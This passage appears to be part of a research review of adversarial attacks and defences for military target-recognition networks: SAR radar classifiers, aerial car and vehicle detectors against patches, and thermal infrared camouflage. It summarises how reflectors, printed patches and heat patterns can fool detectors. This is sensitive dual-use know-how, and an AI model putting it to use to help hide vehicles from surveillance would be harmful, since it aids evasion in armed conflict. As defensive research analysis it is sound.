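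A-ConvNet, a network designed for radar images, had the highest clean accuracy of the nine networks (99.79%) and the lowest accuracy under attack (0.12%). Designing a network for the sensor evidently does not protect it from attack by itself.

Attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less about the network or could change less of the image. An attack that used only the network's final answers cut ResNet18's accuracy to 13.8%, while one limited to changing a small number of pixels left it at 63.6%. The size of the perturbation budget also matters. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested an undefended A-ConvNet on MSTAR with half the budget, 4/255, and it still classified 41.9% of the attacked images correctly.

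### Early defences in American military research

Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, tried adversarial training on simulated radar images of four simple shapes, such as a cone and an hourglass (*Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*). They applied a one-step attack to the received signal before software turned the signal into an image. Accuracy on data that had not been attacked fell from 89.6% to 87.1%.

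Goodwin and colleagues measured robustness mainly by the smallest change that would fool the network on each image, as a share of the image's overall magnitude. With adversarial training, the average rose from 2.01% to 2.13%, but each figure varied by about 0.11 points between training runs, so the improvement could be chance. They then added a second training goal, that similar targets seen from similar angles should get similar internal descriptions. With both goals, the smallest change rose to 2.24% and clean accuracy recovered to 88.9%. The similarity goal alone gave 92.1% clean accuracy, so adding adversarial training to it lowered clean accuracy by about three points. In an initial study of accuracy under attack, limited to the cones, training with both goals improved accuracy as the changes grew larger.

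In *Advanced techniques for robust SAR ATR*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2020) considered noise and faulty signals as well as opponents. For MSTAR they altered the image pixels, and for CVDome, another public Air Force data set, they altered the radar signal before forming the images. Majumder, a co-author, later summarised the work in a set of slides, *Adversarial ML Radar Literature* (2024).

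Adversarial training improved accuracy by up to 10% under extended operating conditions, in which the test images differ more from the training images than they do in MSTAR's standard test. When the signal contained phase errors, it prevented accuracy losses of up to 40%. These errors can arise when a radar's estimate of its own position is wrong, and they blur the image because SAR depends on combining echoes in phase. Both figures are best cases, but they suggest that adversarial training can be worthwhile even without an attack. More complex networks gained more from it.

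### The price on MSTAR

Xu and colleagues also compared several defences for ResNet18, including contrastive pretraining. In this method, the network first learns, without labels, to give an image and its attacked copy nearly the same internal description. Engineers then train it as a classifier in the usual way. The best result came from following this with a fast form of adversarial training that uses a one-step attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

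| Training of ResNet18 | Clean | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 16/255 | Clean, with 10% of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.65 | 2.02 | 1.86 | 77.15 |
| Plain adversarial training | 86.23 | 79.13 | 69.98 | 42.76 |
| TRADES | 90.85 | 80.87 | 66.02 | 40.87 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 95.09 | 80.92 | 60.74 | 64.45 |
| Contrastive pretraining, then fast adversarial training | 96.99 | 95.38 | 92.16 | not tested |

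Plain adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11.4 points when all the labels were available, and by 34 points with a tenth of them, or about 27 images per vehicle. Tsipras and colleagues had found that attacked copies can act as extra examples and raise accuracy when the training set is small, but that did not happen here. The 34-point drop is the more relevant figure for an army with a few dozen pictures of a new vehicle. With contrastive pretraining the drop was only 13 points, which fits the theory that unlabelled images can stand in for labelled ones.

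The figures under attack are less trustworthy. Xu and colleagues built every adversarial example against the ordinary network and, to have a common measure, tested the defended networks on the same examples. This means they tested only transfer attacks. Running PGD afresh on each defended network would very likely have given lower numbers. The 95.38% in the last row is the most suspect, because doubling the budget takes away only three more points.

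Xu and colleagues' results on ships show how little a test can reveal when the attack is aimed at another network. They used 334 training images and 86 test images from FUSAR-Ship, a public set of ship images from a Chinese radar satellite. The undefended ResNet18 identified 60 of the 86 ships. After adversarial training it identified 52 without an attack, and still identified 52 under PGD at both 8/255 and 16/255.

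The figures for clean images don't have this flaw, but they may overstate the practical loss because the ordinary network may have relied partly on the grass around the vehicles. Xu and colleagues mapped which parts of an image drove each network's answer, and found that the ordinary network responded to a wide area while the defended ones concentrated on the centre, where the vehicle is. If that holds across MSTAR, some of the 11-point loss comes from no longer using background cues that would not help on other ground. The evidence is a small number of example images, though, and nobody has yet measured how much of the loss is due to the vehicle and how much to the background.

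### Contrastive training with labels

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FACTUAL*, extended the contrastive idea by using the labels during pretraining. Their network learns to place all images of a tank, clean or attacked, close together and away from images of other vehicles. They cut random patches from the MSTAR images to get 27,000 training images and added two attacked copies of each, for 81,000 in all. One copy had a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255, and the other had three artificial bright points on the vehicle that imitate small reflectors.

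The resulting network, a ResNet50, classified 99.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.6% for the same network with ordinary training, so it did not show the usual loss of clean accuracy. It classified 89.6% of images correctly under PGD, and 94.4% of a test set that mixed both attacks.

These would be the best figures in the radar literature if the test was hard, but there is reason to doubt that it was. Wang and colleagues don't specify which network they built the PGD attack against. They write that they followed the settings of Xu and colleagues exactly, which, taken literally, would mean they built it against an undefended network.

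Their comparison with earlier work also contains errors. They list plain adversarial training at 60.47%, both clean and under attack, but that is the ship result. The MSTAR figures are 86.23% clean and 79.13% under attack. For another contrastive method they list 34.43% under attack, a number that Xu and colleagues give in one table, while giving 74.43% in two others. They also omit the combination in the last row above, whose 95.38% is higher than their own 89.6%. The clean result is impressive, but the evidence that this training resists attack better than earlier methods is weak.

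### Three networks under a full-knowledge attack

The most careful measurements come from *ARMOR*, the 2026 radar study by Wickramasinghe and colleagues cited earlier. They trained three networks using 10-step PGD with a total budget of 8/255 per pixel, changing each pixel by up to 2/255 per step. They then tested each trained network with a 20-step attack at the same budget, using that network's gradients.

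AlexNet is a large general-purpose image network from 2012. Attn-CNN is a small radar network whose "attention" mechanism gives some parts of the image more weight. Two-Stream is smaller still and processes fine detail and overall shape in parallel. For MSTAR, each network had 2,747 training images and 2,425 test images. For a five-class selection from FUSAR-Ship, each had 500 and 4,006.

| Network | Size (MB) | MSTAR clean (%) | MSTAR robust (%) | Ships clean (%) | Ships robust (%) |
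|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 1.96 | 97.57 | 75.71 | 54.52 | 42.36 |
| AlexNet | 228.12 | 92.29 | 75.42 | 44.96 | 39.04 |
| Two-Stream | 1.01 | 94.76 | 83.79 | 52.05 | 41.81 |

On MSTAR, adversarial training works in the usual sense. Undefended networks classify about 2% of attacked images correctly at this budget, while adversarially trained ones classify 75% to 84% correctly. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget was about 71% in 2023. However, MSTAR is an easier test because its test views are nearly the same as the training views, and attacks are easier to resist on familiar views than on new ones. The attack also ran only once per image, starting from the unaltered image, and trying several starting points might find some more errors.

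The ship results are much worse, mainly because the networks misidentify about half of the ships even in unaltered images. They had an average of 100 training images per class, and Wickramasinghe and colleagues blame the data set, in which some classes have far more images than others. Adversarial training may also have reduced accuracy, as it did for Xu and colleagues when they had few labels. *ARMOR* contains no results for the same networks with ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training changed accuracy on either the ships or MSTAR. Attn-CNN's 97.57% on MSTAR is within the range that Xu and colleagues found for ordinary networks, and the other two networks fall below it, but the comparison is rough because the designs differ.

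The most robust network in the table is the smallest, and AlexNet, which is more than 200 times its size, does no better than Attn-CNN. By contrast, Wickramasinghe and colleagues remark that adversarial training often calls for wider or deeper networks, and Inkawhich and colleagues saw larger gains in more complex ones. The three networks compared here differ in much more than size, so the results don't refute the theory that small networks have to give up more. They do mean that a drone or satellite with little memory isn't necessarily worse off.

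### Making a robust network small enough to carry

Once trained, an adversarially trained network takes no longer to classify an image than an ordinary network of the same design. But engineers normally shrink networks before installing them on small aircraft and satellites, and shrinking could remove the robustness gained in training. Most of *ARMOR* deals with this problem.

Its method is pruning, which deletes parts of a trained network. The software works on channels, groups of weights that each produce one of the network's internal feature maps. For each channel, it estimates how much memory or time deleting it would save and how much the network depends on it. It deletes the channel with the highest ratio of saving to importance, runs PGD on a small set of images to measure robust accuracy, and repeats until robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value. Engineers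 then give the smaller network ten more passes of adversarial training and store most of its weights as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals.

AlexNet shrank from 228 MB to 12.5 MB and needed about a third as much arithmetic. Its robust accuracy on MSTAR fell 2.3 points, from 75.42% to 73.11%, and its clean accuracy did not fall. Two-Stream shrank from 1.01 MB to 0.18 MB and lost 1.3 points of robust accuracy. These losses are small compared with the gap of about 73 points between defended and undefended networks.

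Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran the pruned networks on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for one task. The chip classified an image with the small AlexNet in 0.22 milliseconds, whereas the full AlexNet took 10.9 milliseconds on a server processor and 1.08 on a graphics card. Much of that gain comes from the pruning and the simpler numbers, since the graphics card took 0.40 milliseconds with the same small network. The chip's own advantage is clearer in energy, since it used 6 millijoules per image against 32. A radar takes far longer than a millisecond to collect the echoes for an image, so on a satellite the savings in energy and memory probably matter more than the speed.

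On a smaller chip, comparable to those built for use in space, harder pruning cut Attn-CNN's run time from 17.4 to 3.3 milliseconds. Its clean accuracy fell only from 97.53% to 97.15%, but its robust accuracy fell from 75.71% to 70.76%. A test of clean accuracy alone would have missed this loss of robustness, so a defended network needs to be retested under attack after any change, even routine compression.

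### Range profiles

There seem to be no comparable published figures for range profiles. Work on their robustness has mostly dealt with jamming, in which an opponent transmits signals at the radar. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025; HRRP stands for high-resolution range profile) considers a jammer that copies slices of the radar's pulse and sends them back. The copies produce false peaks and destroy the pattern of echoes that a network uses to recognize a vehicle. According to *JointHRRP-Net*, most recognition methods for range profiles still assume that the input contains only the target, or the target with mild corruption.

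Jamming resembles a digital attack in that the jammer's signal adds to the target's echoes in the data the model receives, and the opponent needs no access to the computer to do this. But jamming adds strong false echoes, while PGD makes faint changes to every value, so training against PGD might not make a model any more resistant to jamming.

Theory is also inconclusive about what adversarial training would achieve on range profiles. A profile has far fewer values than a SAR image, so small changes have less chance to add up. But profiles from different classes are more likely to overlap, which leaves a network little room to become robust without losing accuracy.

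### What a pixel budget means for a radar

An opponent on the ground can change surfaces and reflectors but cannot edit pixels directly. When a metal corner on a tank sends back an echo, the imaging software turns it into a bright spot with fainter streaks around it. One reflector therefore changes a few pixels by a large amount, which can far exceed a per-pixel limit of 8/255, and leaves most of the image unchanged. PGD, by contrast, may alter every pixel within that limit.

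What the budget allows also depends on how the software converts echoes into brightness. On a linear scale from 0 to 1, 8/255 (0.031) is about 3% of the maximum brightness. A shadow pixel at 0.01 could become four times as bright, while a pixel at 0.90 could change by only about a thirtieth. Goodwin and colleagues used a logarithmic scale on which one unit covers 50 decibels. On that scale, the same step would let every pixel change in amplitude by about a fifth. Neither limit corresponds to a particular amount of metal on a tank.

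Goodwin and colleagues attacked the radar signal before image formation, which is a little closer to what an opponent could do. But they concede that such an attack makes slight changes across the whole radar response, and that these changes may not correspond to any single feature someone could add to a target, such as a groove or an antenna.

Peng and colleagues tested whether the difference matters. They used a standard physical model of how simple shapes, such as metal corners and cylinders, reflect radar waves, and passed the computed echo through the same imaging steps as a real one. They then added the result to measured MSTAR images, searching for the reflectors that would most mislead the network. They did all this on a computer, and tests with real reflectors could give different results. They trained one A-ConvNet on PGD attacks at 4/255 and another on images with three computed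 reflectors. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | Undefended | Trained on PGD | Trained on reflectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.1 | 96.5 | 97.4 |
| PGD at 4/255 | 41.9 | 86.5 | 13.4 |
| One reflector | 39.6 | 39.3 | 80.8 |
| Two reflectors | 17.6 | 19.3 | 62.5 |
| Three reflectors | 8.1 | 10.9 | 46.3 |

Training on PGD attacks more than doubled the network's accuracy under PGD but made practically no difference against reflectors. An army that measured robustness with PGD, as is usual, would find 86.5% accuracy and might conclude that the network was hardened, although a single well-placed reflector would fool it about as often as before.

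This also limits Xu and colleagues' conclusion that a network that resists PGD will probably resist other attacks. Their adversarially trained ResNet18 scored between 74% and 86% against nine attacks, but all nine were transfer attacks that alter pixels directly.

Training on reflectors made the network more resistant to them and lowered its clean accuracy by less than one point, but three reflectors still fooled it more than half the time. The training also lowered accuracy under PGD from 41.9% to 13.4%, well below that of the undefended network. Tramèr and Boneh had proved for their simplified data that increasing resistance to one kind of change can reduce resistance to another, and the same effect appeared here with measured radar images.

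The importance of the 13.4% to an army depends on whether PGD patterns could reach the model. Peng and colleagues found that simple blurring removed most of the patterns' effect. Across eight networks, PGD fooled the networks on 42.4% of images before blurring and 5.7% after, while the rate for a single reflector fell only from 53.7% to 43.0%. The PGD budget in that experiment was below 1/255, and stronger patterns would presumably survive blurring better. Even so, defending against reflectors looks like a better use of effort than defending against PGD.

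Training on PGD and reflector attacks together might avoid the choice between them. Wang and colleagues did this, and their 94.4% accuracy on mixed attacks suggests that one network can learn to resist both. But their reflectors seem to have been much weaker than those of Peng and colleagues, because their undefended network still classified 44.5% of the mixed set correctly. If half of that set was PGD images and the network misclassified nearly all of them, its accuracy on the images with three reflectors must have been almost 90%, compared with the 8.1% that Peng and colleagues found. Nobody appears to have trained a network on both PGD and the stronger reflectors.

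Other researchers have tried to build knowledge of radar into the network. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* describes a model that reconstructs the target from an attacked image. It uses the target's strongest scattering points as a guide because their layout changes less under adversarial perturbations than visual features do. This is a sensible defense against attacks that slightly change every pixel. However, an opponent can add strong scattering points by bolting reflectors to the hull, so the hard test for such a model is an adaptive attack that adds a few of them.

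## Laboratory results on visible-light detectors in aerial imagery

Searching drone or satellite photographs requires a detector rather than a classifier, and adversarial training usually lowers a detector's clean accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points. Most of the evidence for this drop comes from everyday ground-level photographs. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) calls overhead detection a relatively underexplored target for attacks, and researchers have studied defences for it even less.

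### Hiding military vehicles from a detector

Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, showed that an undefended detector can fail badly on military vehicles. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) used public videos of nine vehicles driving in circles 1 to 4.5 kilometres from the camera. Seven are Soviet military designs, including a T-72 tank and a self-propelled howitzer, and the others are a pickup and an SUV. The videos are long-range surveillance footage showing the vehicles from the side, not overhead imagery. The team had trained the detector, a widely used fast model called YOLOv3, on the same vehicles.

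The team then computed one faint pattern and added it to every frame, changing no pixel by more than 8/255. They built it from footage of only two vehicles, an infantry fighting vehicle and the SUV, and tested it on the other seven. In daytime thermal video, it cut average precision by a median of more than 95%. In visible light, the cut averaged 75%, ranging from 55% for an armoured personnel carrier to 96% for the pickup. Average precision for the T-72 fell from 0.93 to 0.20. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect in the thermal test, so the damage came from the pattern's design, not from slightly lower image quality.

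The attacker needs very little footage but must have a full copy of the model and access to the camera feed. The pattern also has to suit the system. One made for visible light cut precision by only 7% on daytime thermal video and 2% at night. Each sensor had a separately trained detector, so the weaker effect may be due to the change of detector as much as the change of sensor. Van Lier and colleagues did not test any defence.

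### Why detectors are harder to train

A classifier has one loss. A detector has two, one for naming each object and one for placing the box around it:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{location}}$$

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, computed the gradients of the class loss and the location loss separately and found that they only partly align. Suppose brightening a pixel would raise the class loss by 0.3 and lower the location loss by 0.2. An attack on the total loss brightens the pixel, because the sum rises by 0.1, but this also makes the box more accurate. If this happens at many pixels, the attack is weaker than its budget allows, and the detector trains on examples that are too easy.

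Their remedy was to make two attacked images from each photograph, one against each loss, and train on whichever gave the higher total loss. A perfect search for the highest total loss could never do worse than this rule, since it considers those two images and many more. Any advantage of the rule must therefore come from the rough one-step attack they used in training to save time.

Scenes with many objects add another difficulty. In *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) point out that one object with a very large loss, or one very common class, can dominate the total loss. In an image of twenty trucks and one missile launcher, a plain average gives the launcher about a twentieth of the weight. An attack on that average may leave the launcher almost untouched, so training would do little to help the model detect it under attack. Chen,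 Kung and Chen capped each object's loss and averaged within each class before combining the classes, which would give the launcher half the weight.

In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) examined a conflict between training on clean images and training on attacked ones. They took an adversarially trained detector, trained it a little further on one batch of images, and measured the loss on another batch. Training on either kind of image raised the loss on most images of the other kind. In some of the network's early layers, the two kinds required opposite changes to the parameters.

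Dong, Wei and Lin concluded that one set of parameters could not work well on both clean and attacked images. They added a small network that estimates whether an image has been attacked and adjusts the detector's filters accordingly. By their figures, this nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy on clean images, leaving the detector only two points below an ordinary one.

### A stricter test

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, retested all three defences. Earlier tests had used PGD with steps as large as the whole budget of 8/255. Li, Chen and Hu kept the budget but cut each step to a quarter of that size, which strengthens the attack.

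The table compares the original results with theirs, as mean average precision in per cent for SSD, an early fast detector, on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of everyday object. The attack targets the class loss.

| Training | Clean, first report | Attacked, first report | Clean, re-test | Attacked, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 to 77.5 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 76.2 | 1.3 |
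| Plain adversarial training | 38.7 | 18.3 | 54.8 | 20.7 |
| Stronger of two attacks (2019) | 48.0 | 29.1 | 55.3 | 19.6 |
| Balanced by class (2021) | 51.3 | 22.4 | 54.2 | 21.0 |
| Filters adjusted to the image (2022) | 75.4 | 41.5 | 75.4 | 0.7 |

The 2022 defence failed when Li, Chen and Hu tested the model that Dong, Wei and Lin had released, changing only the attack's step size. Precision under attack fell from 41.5% to 0.7%, which is worse than with no defence. The added network had learned to recognise attacks made in large steps, and it did not stop attacks made in several small steps. The model's high clean accuracy was not an achievement, because it had no real protection that would have lowered that accuracy.

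The other two defences held up, but neither did noticeably better than plain adversarial training. This weakens Zhang and Wang's explanation that accuracy was lost because the two gradients conflict. The gradients do conflict, but a method designed to avoid the conflict had no noticeable advantage once the test was strict and the plain version was properly trained. Zhang and Wang trained their detectors from scratch, while Li, Chen and Hu started from a working detector, which may account for most of the gap between 38.7% and 54.8%.

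All the methods that worked still reduced accuracy on clean images by more than 20 points. On COCO, a harder set with 80 classes, Chen, Kung and Chen reported that their detector's precision on clean images fell from 45.1% to 23.7%.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Li, Chen and Hu found a better way to reduce the drawbacks of adversarial training. A detector has a backbone, a general image network that turns pixels into features, and further modules that use those features to place boxes and name objects. Engineers normally take a backbone already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and then train the whole detector on a smaller detection set. Earlier defences used adversarial training only in the second stage. Li, Chen and Hu started with a backbone that had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet.

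Faster R-CNN, a more accurate detector than SSD, scored 80.4% on clean VOC images and 0.1% under attack after ordinary training. After adversarial training with an ordinary backbone, it scored 58.5% on clean images and 19.0% under attack. A robust backbone raised these scores to 69.7% and 32.2%, which cut the loss of clean accuracy by about half. This agrees with the theory that robustness needs more training examples than ordinary accuracy does, since ImageNet supplies the extra examples.

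Several such backbones are free to download, so an army could try this cheaply. But they were trained on ground-level photographs, and Li, Chen and Hu did not test them on overhead views. An opponent can download them too. Li, Chen and Hu found that attacks transferred more easily between detectors that shared a backbone, so a public backbone gives the opponent a good starting point for a transfer attack.

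Small objects remained a weakness, which matters because vehicles often fill only a few pixels of an overhead image. On COCO, with an attack budget of 4/255 and a measure that demands more accurate boxes, three detectors with robust backbones scored 5% to 7% on small objects under attack and 22% to 27% on large ones. Without an attack, they scored 12% to 17% on small objects, compared with 19% to 27% for the same detectors after ordinary training. Most of the errors under attack were missed objects and background reported as objects. If this pattern held in a search for tanks, the detectors would miss vehicles and raise false alarms more often than they would label a tank as a truck.

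Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) report one exception to the rule that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, they used attacked images as extra training data and raised clean accuracy on COCO by up to 1.1 points. A network rescales its internal values using running averages, and they kept one set of averages for clean images and another for attacked ones, then discarded the second set after training. Accuracy under blur, noise and similar natural distortions rose by up to 3.8 points. Those distortions and a change of data set were their main tests of robustness, so the method looks useful against haze or camera shake, but there is less evidence that it would help against an opponent who has the model.

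### Training against patches

An opponent without access to the camera feed would have to put a pattern on the vehicle. Training against such patches seems to reduce accuracy on unaltered images far less than training against faint changes to every pixel, but it gives only limited protection.

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) made a patch that hides people from the detector YOLOv10. They then trained the detector with such patches pasted on about a quarter of the people in its training photographs, made a new patch against the hardened detector, and trained it again, continuing for five rounds. Average precision on images without patches began at 0.59 and stayed at or above 0.58 in the versions trained on one new patch per round.

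Hardened detectors resisted the first patch better than the original detector, but patches from later rounds reduced performance much more on average. Pasting a plain grey square on people lowered precision to about 0.52 just by covering part of them. In the simplest version of the experiment, adversarial patches lowered it by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at worst. Training on the patches from all earlier rounds helped, but Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough against an opponent who keeps adapting.

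Patches also cause problems in training that faint noise does not. Bayer and colleagues warn that if too many training objects carry a patch, the detector learns to treat the patch as part of the object and reports objects that are not there. An opponent could exploit this by laying patches on empty ground. In *PBCAT*, a study of person detection, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) placed each patch at a random spot within the bounding box, because a detector could otherwise infer the box's location from a patch in a fixed position.

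They also found that doubling the size of the patches made the trained detector much less robust. They guess that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from, or that the network is too small for the task. This is a problem for training directly against patterns that cover a whole vehicle. Li, Zhu and colleagues instead used small patches combined with faint noise over the entire image.

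### A street camera and 780 training images

Labelled overhead images are scarce. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first version of DOTA, one of the most widely used aerial datasets, has 1,411 training images, although each can show many objects. COCO has 118,287 training images. Overhead views are also harder to learn because vehicles can point in any direction and appear at very different sizes and against complicated backgrounds.

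In *ARMOR*, a paper on car detection, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied how to defend a detector with little training data. Their main test used 843 images from a fixed camera looking down on a side street, the first 780 for training and the last 63 for testing. They took a YOLOv3 detector already trained to detect cars in other aerial imagery and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the street images. The attacker puts one patch on a car's roof.

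The researchers tried adversarial fine-tuning, including Zhang and Wang's method, but left it out of their tables because it was unstable and performed poorly in every test. Without figures, readers cannot judge how badly it failed or whether better settings would have made it work. The researchers also object that fine-tuning on little data requires a robust starting model, which may not exist for detection. Li, Chen and Hu had shown that a robust backbone from ordinary image classification can serve as that starting point. The study most clearly lacks a comparison with a detector built on such a backbone.

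Their alternative has three training phases, none of which optimises an attack. The first is ordinary fine-tuning. The second blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts a patch of random pixels on each car, so the detector has to recognise partly covered cars without using the surrounding street as a cue. The third mixes these images with full ones. The masking and the patches require no extra labelling because they use only the boxes already needed to train the detector.

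The table gives the detector's mean confidence that a real car is a car. Detectors of this kind usually report an object when confidence exceeds 0.50. In both columns, the detector's training included images with artificial rain, snow, fog and changes in lighting.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Masking and random patches |
|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, transfer patch | 0.36 | 0.73 |
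| Street, adaptive patch | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Street, printed transfer patch | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Drone over a car park, no patch | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Drone, transfer patch | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Drone, adaptive patch | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed transfer patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The improvement is large and comes with a drop of only 0.04 in clean confidence on the street. The transfer test is also harder than it sounds, because the attacker has the model the defender started from and the same training images. Three other defences, including one that finds patches and blanks them out, stayed at 0.30 or below under the adaptive patch.

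With a mean confidence of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.20, about a quarter of the patched cars would score below 0.50 and be missed, if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Wang, Lau and colleagues also tried five variants of the adaptive attack, which left mean confidence between 0.48 and 0.66. At 0.48, the detector would miss about half of the cars. They did not run these variants against the other defences, where confidence might also have dropped further.

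The new method's advantage almost disappears when measured by average precision, which was 0.97 under the adaptive patch, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning. Average precision depends on how the scores rank, so a value of 0.95 means that the patched cars still scored higher than nearly everything else in the scene, even though their mean confidence was only 0.14. An operator who lowered the reporting threshold far enough would detect most of them with few false alarms.

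That remedy probably depends on the fixed camera. The test images show the same street as the training images, so the detector can learn to score that background close to zero. Over unfamiliar ground, a threshold low enough to detect the patched cars might also make the detector mistake sheds, rocks and shadows for cars.

### What each step contributes

Wang, Lau and colleagues added the steps one at a time. The first three numeric columns give mean confidence, and the last two give average precision.

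| Training | Clean | Transfer patch | Adaptive patch | Precision, clean | Precision, adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Weather effects added | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Random patches added | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Then masked images | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Mixed images in place of masked ones | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
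| Masked images, then mixed ones | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Masking the background raises confidence under the adaptive patch the most, from 0.25 to 0.59. Used alone, however, it cuts precision on clean images to 0.64, because a network that has only seen cars against black learns to report anything that is not black. A final training phase on mixed images removes those false reports and keeps the confidence. The order of training matters, since leaving out the phase with only masked images lowers confidence from 0.62 to 0.49.

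Training with random patches helps more against the transfer patch than against the adaptive one. The detector learns to recognize a car with something on its roof, which helps against any patch but does not counter the particular pattern an attacker has computed.

Adding weather effects raised average precision under the adaptive patch from 0.27 to 0.95. On this street, it accounted for most of the improvement in ranking patched cars above the background. Wang, Lau and colleagues say that this step does not improve robustness, because confidence rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, but the gain in average precision suggests it deserves more credit. Imitation rain and fog are also standard practice and require no knowledge of attacks.

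Radar networks trained on MSTAR learned to recognise the grass around the vehicles. Masking is appealing for military use because a detector trained partly on images without any background should depend less on such surroundings. But it may also become worse at finding partly hidden vehicles, since tracks in mud or a position on a road can help to locate them.

### Printed patches and moving cars

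The tests with printed patches are the strongest part of the evidence, because most studies test only on a computer. Wang, Lau and colleagues stuck a printed transfer patch on the roof of a real car in the same street. The original detector's confidence fell to 0.01 and the ordinary fine-tuned detector's to 0.38, while confidence with the new method stayed at 0.75. These figures are close to those for digital patches, so printing and daylight did not much weaken the attack or the defence. The researchers did not print an adaptive patch, the type that produced lower figures in the digital tests.

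Wang, Lau and colleagues filmed three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors to study motion blur safely, then tested the detectors trained on the street on this footage. The defended detector still did better against the patch, but without a patch its confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.27, so it would probably miss more than a quarter of unpatched cars. The researchers suspect that blur does more harm to a detector forced to rely on the look of the car itself, because blur changes that look. They give no results for the toys standing still, so the toys themselves may partly explain the low confidence. Either way, the defence's loss on unpatched cars was small on the street but does not stay small in conditions missing from the training images.

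Other changes did less harm. When simulated bad weather was added to the test images, the defended detector kept a mean confidence of 0.54 under the adaptive patch. A patch made for YOLOv3 was also tested on a much smaller detector, of a size that suits a drone. It lowered confidence from 0.66 to 0.55 after ordinary fine-tuning, but confidence stayed at 0.68 with the new method. Patches laid on the ground around a car, which the training had not included, left confidence at 0.78. Nobody tried an adaptive version of that attack, which would have taken over 600 times as much computing.

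These results cover only civilian cars at two sites, and mostly one detector. Cars have flat roofs that face an overhead camera, and the tests excluded cars and patches that were partly hidden. A tank has hatches, a turret that turns and often a net over it, and its crew will park it under trees if they can. An army would also have to label images from each new area before fine-tuning, and it usually has the fewest images of the areas where it most needs the detector.

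## Laboratory results on thermal infrared detectors

A printed colour pattern that hides a car from an ordinary camera has little effect on a thermal one, because colour hardly changes the heat a surface gives off. An opponent has to change the apparent temperature of parts of the target, and can do so only coarsely. Engineers might therefore be able to train a detector on most of the possible attacks. In digital tests on pedestrians, adversarial training has cut attack success by between about a third and 70%, and where researchers also measured accuracy on clean images, it did not fall. However, most of those attacks were fairly weak, and the results are little guide to how well the training would protect vehicle detectors.

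### What an opponent can do with heat

The radiation a thermal camera records depends on a surface's temperature and on its emissivity, the amount of heat it radiates compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, put the emissivity of a car's steel body at about 0.8 and that of aluminium at about 0.1. A surface that emits less also reflects more of the heat arriving from the sky and the ground. As a rough rule, two areas of a hull at the same real temperature therefore appear to differ by

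$$\Delta T_{\text{apparent}} \approx (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)\,(T_{\text{hull}} - T_{\text{surroundings}})$$

If the hull is 20 °C warmer than its surroundings, aluminium looks about 14 °C colder than steel. When the hull has cooled to 5 °C above its surroundings, the difference is only 3.5 °C. If the hull becomes colder than its surroundings, aluminium looks warmer than steel. These estimates ignore the camera's wavelength band and the air between the camera and the vehicle, but they show why a pattern designed for a vehicle with its engine running may not work an hour after the engine stops.

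An opponent can also heat or cool parts of the surface to make a pattern. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that heat spreads sideways and blurs the pattern's edges, that moving air carries the heat away, and that heaters drain their batteries. Cooling pads need no battery but warm up. The pads used in *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) stayed at 24 °C for about four hours.

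It is less clear how much a loss of contrast protects the detector. In *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023) varied the brightness of simulated blocks on pedestrians. Attack success was 74% with very dark blocks and 28% with blocks about as bright as the people. But when Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a different pattern in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, success stayed between 52% and 62% at every brightness. Warm weather might therefore weaken some patterns much more than others.

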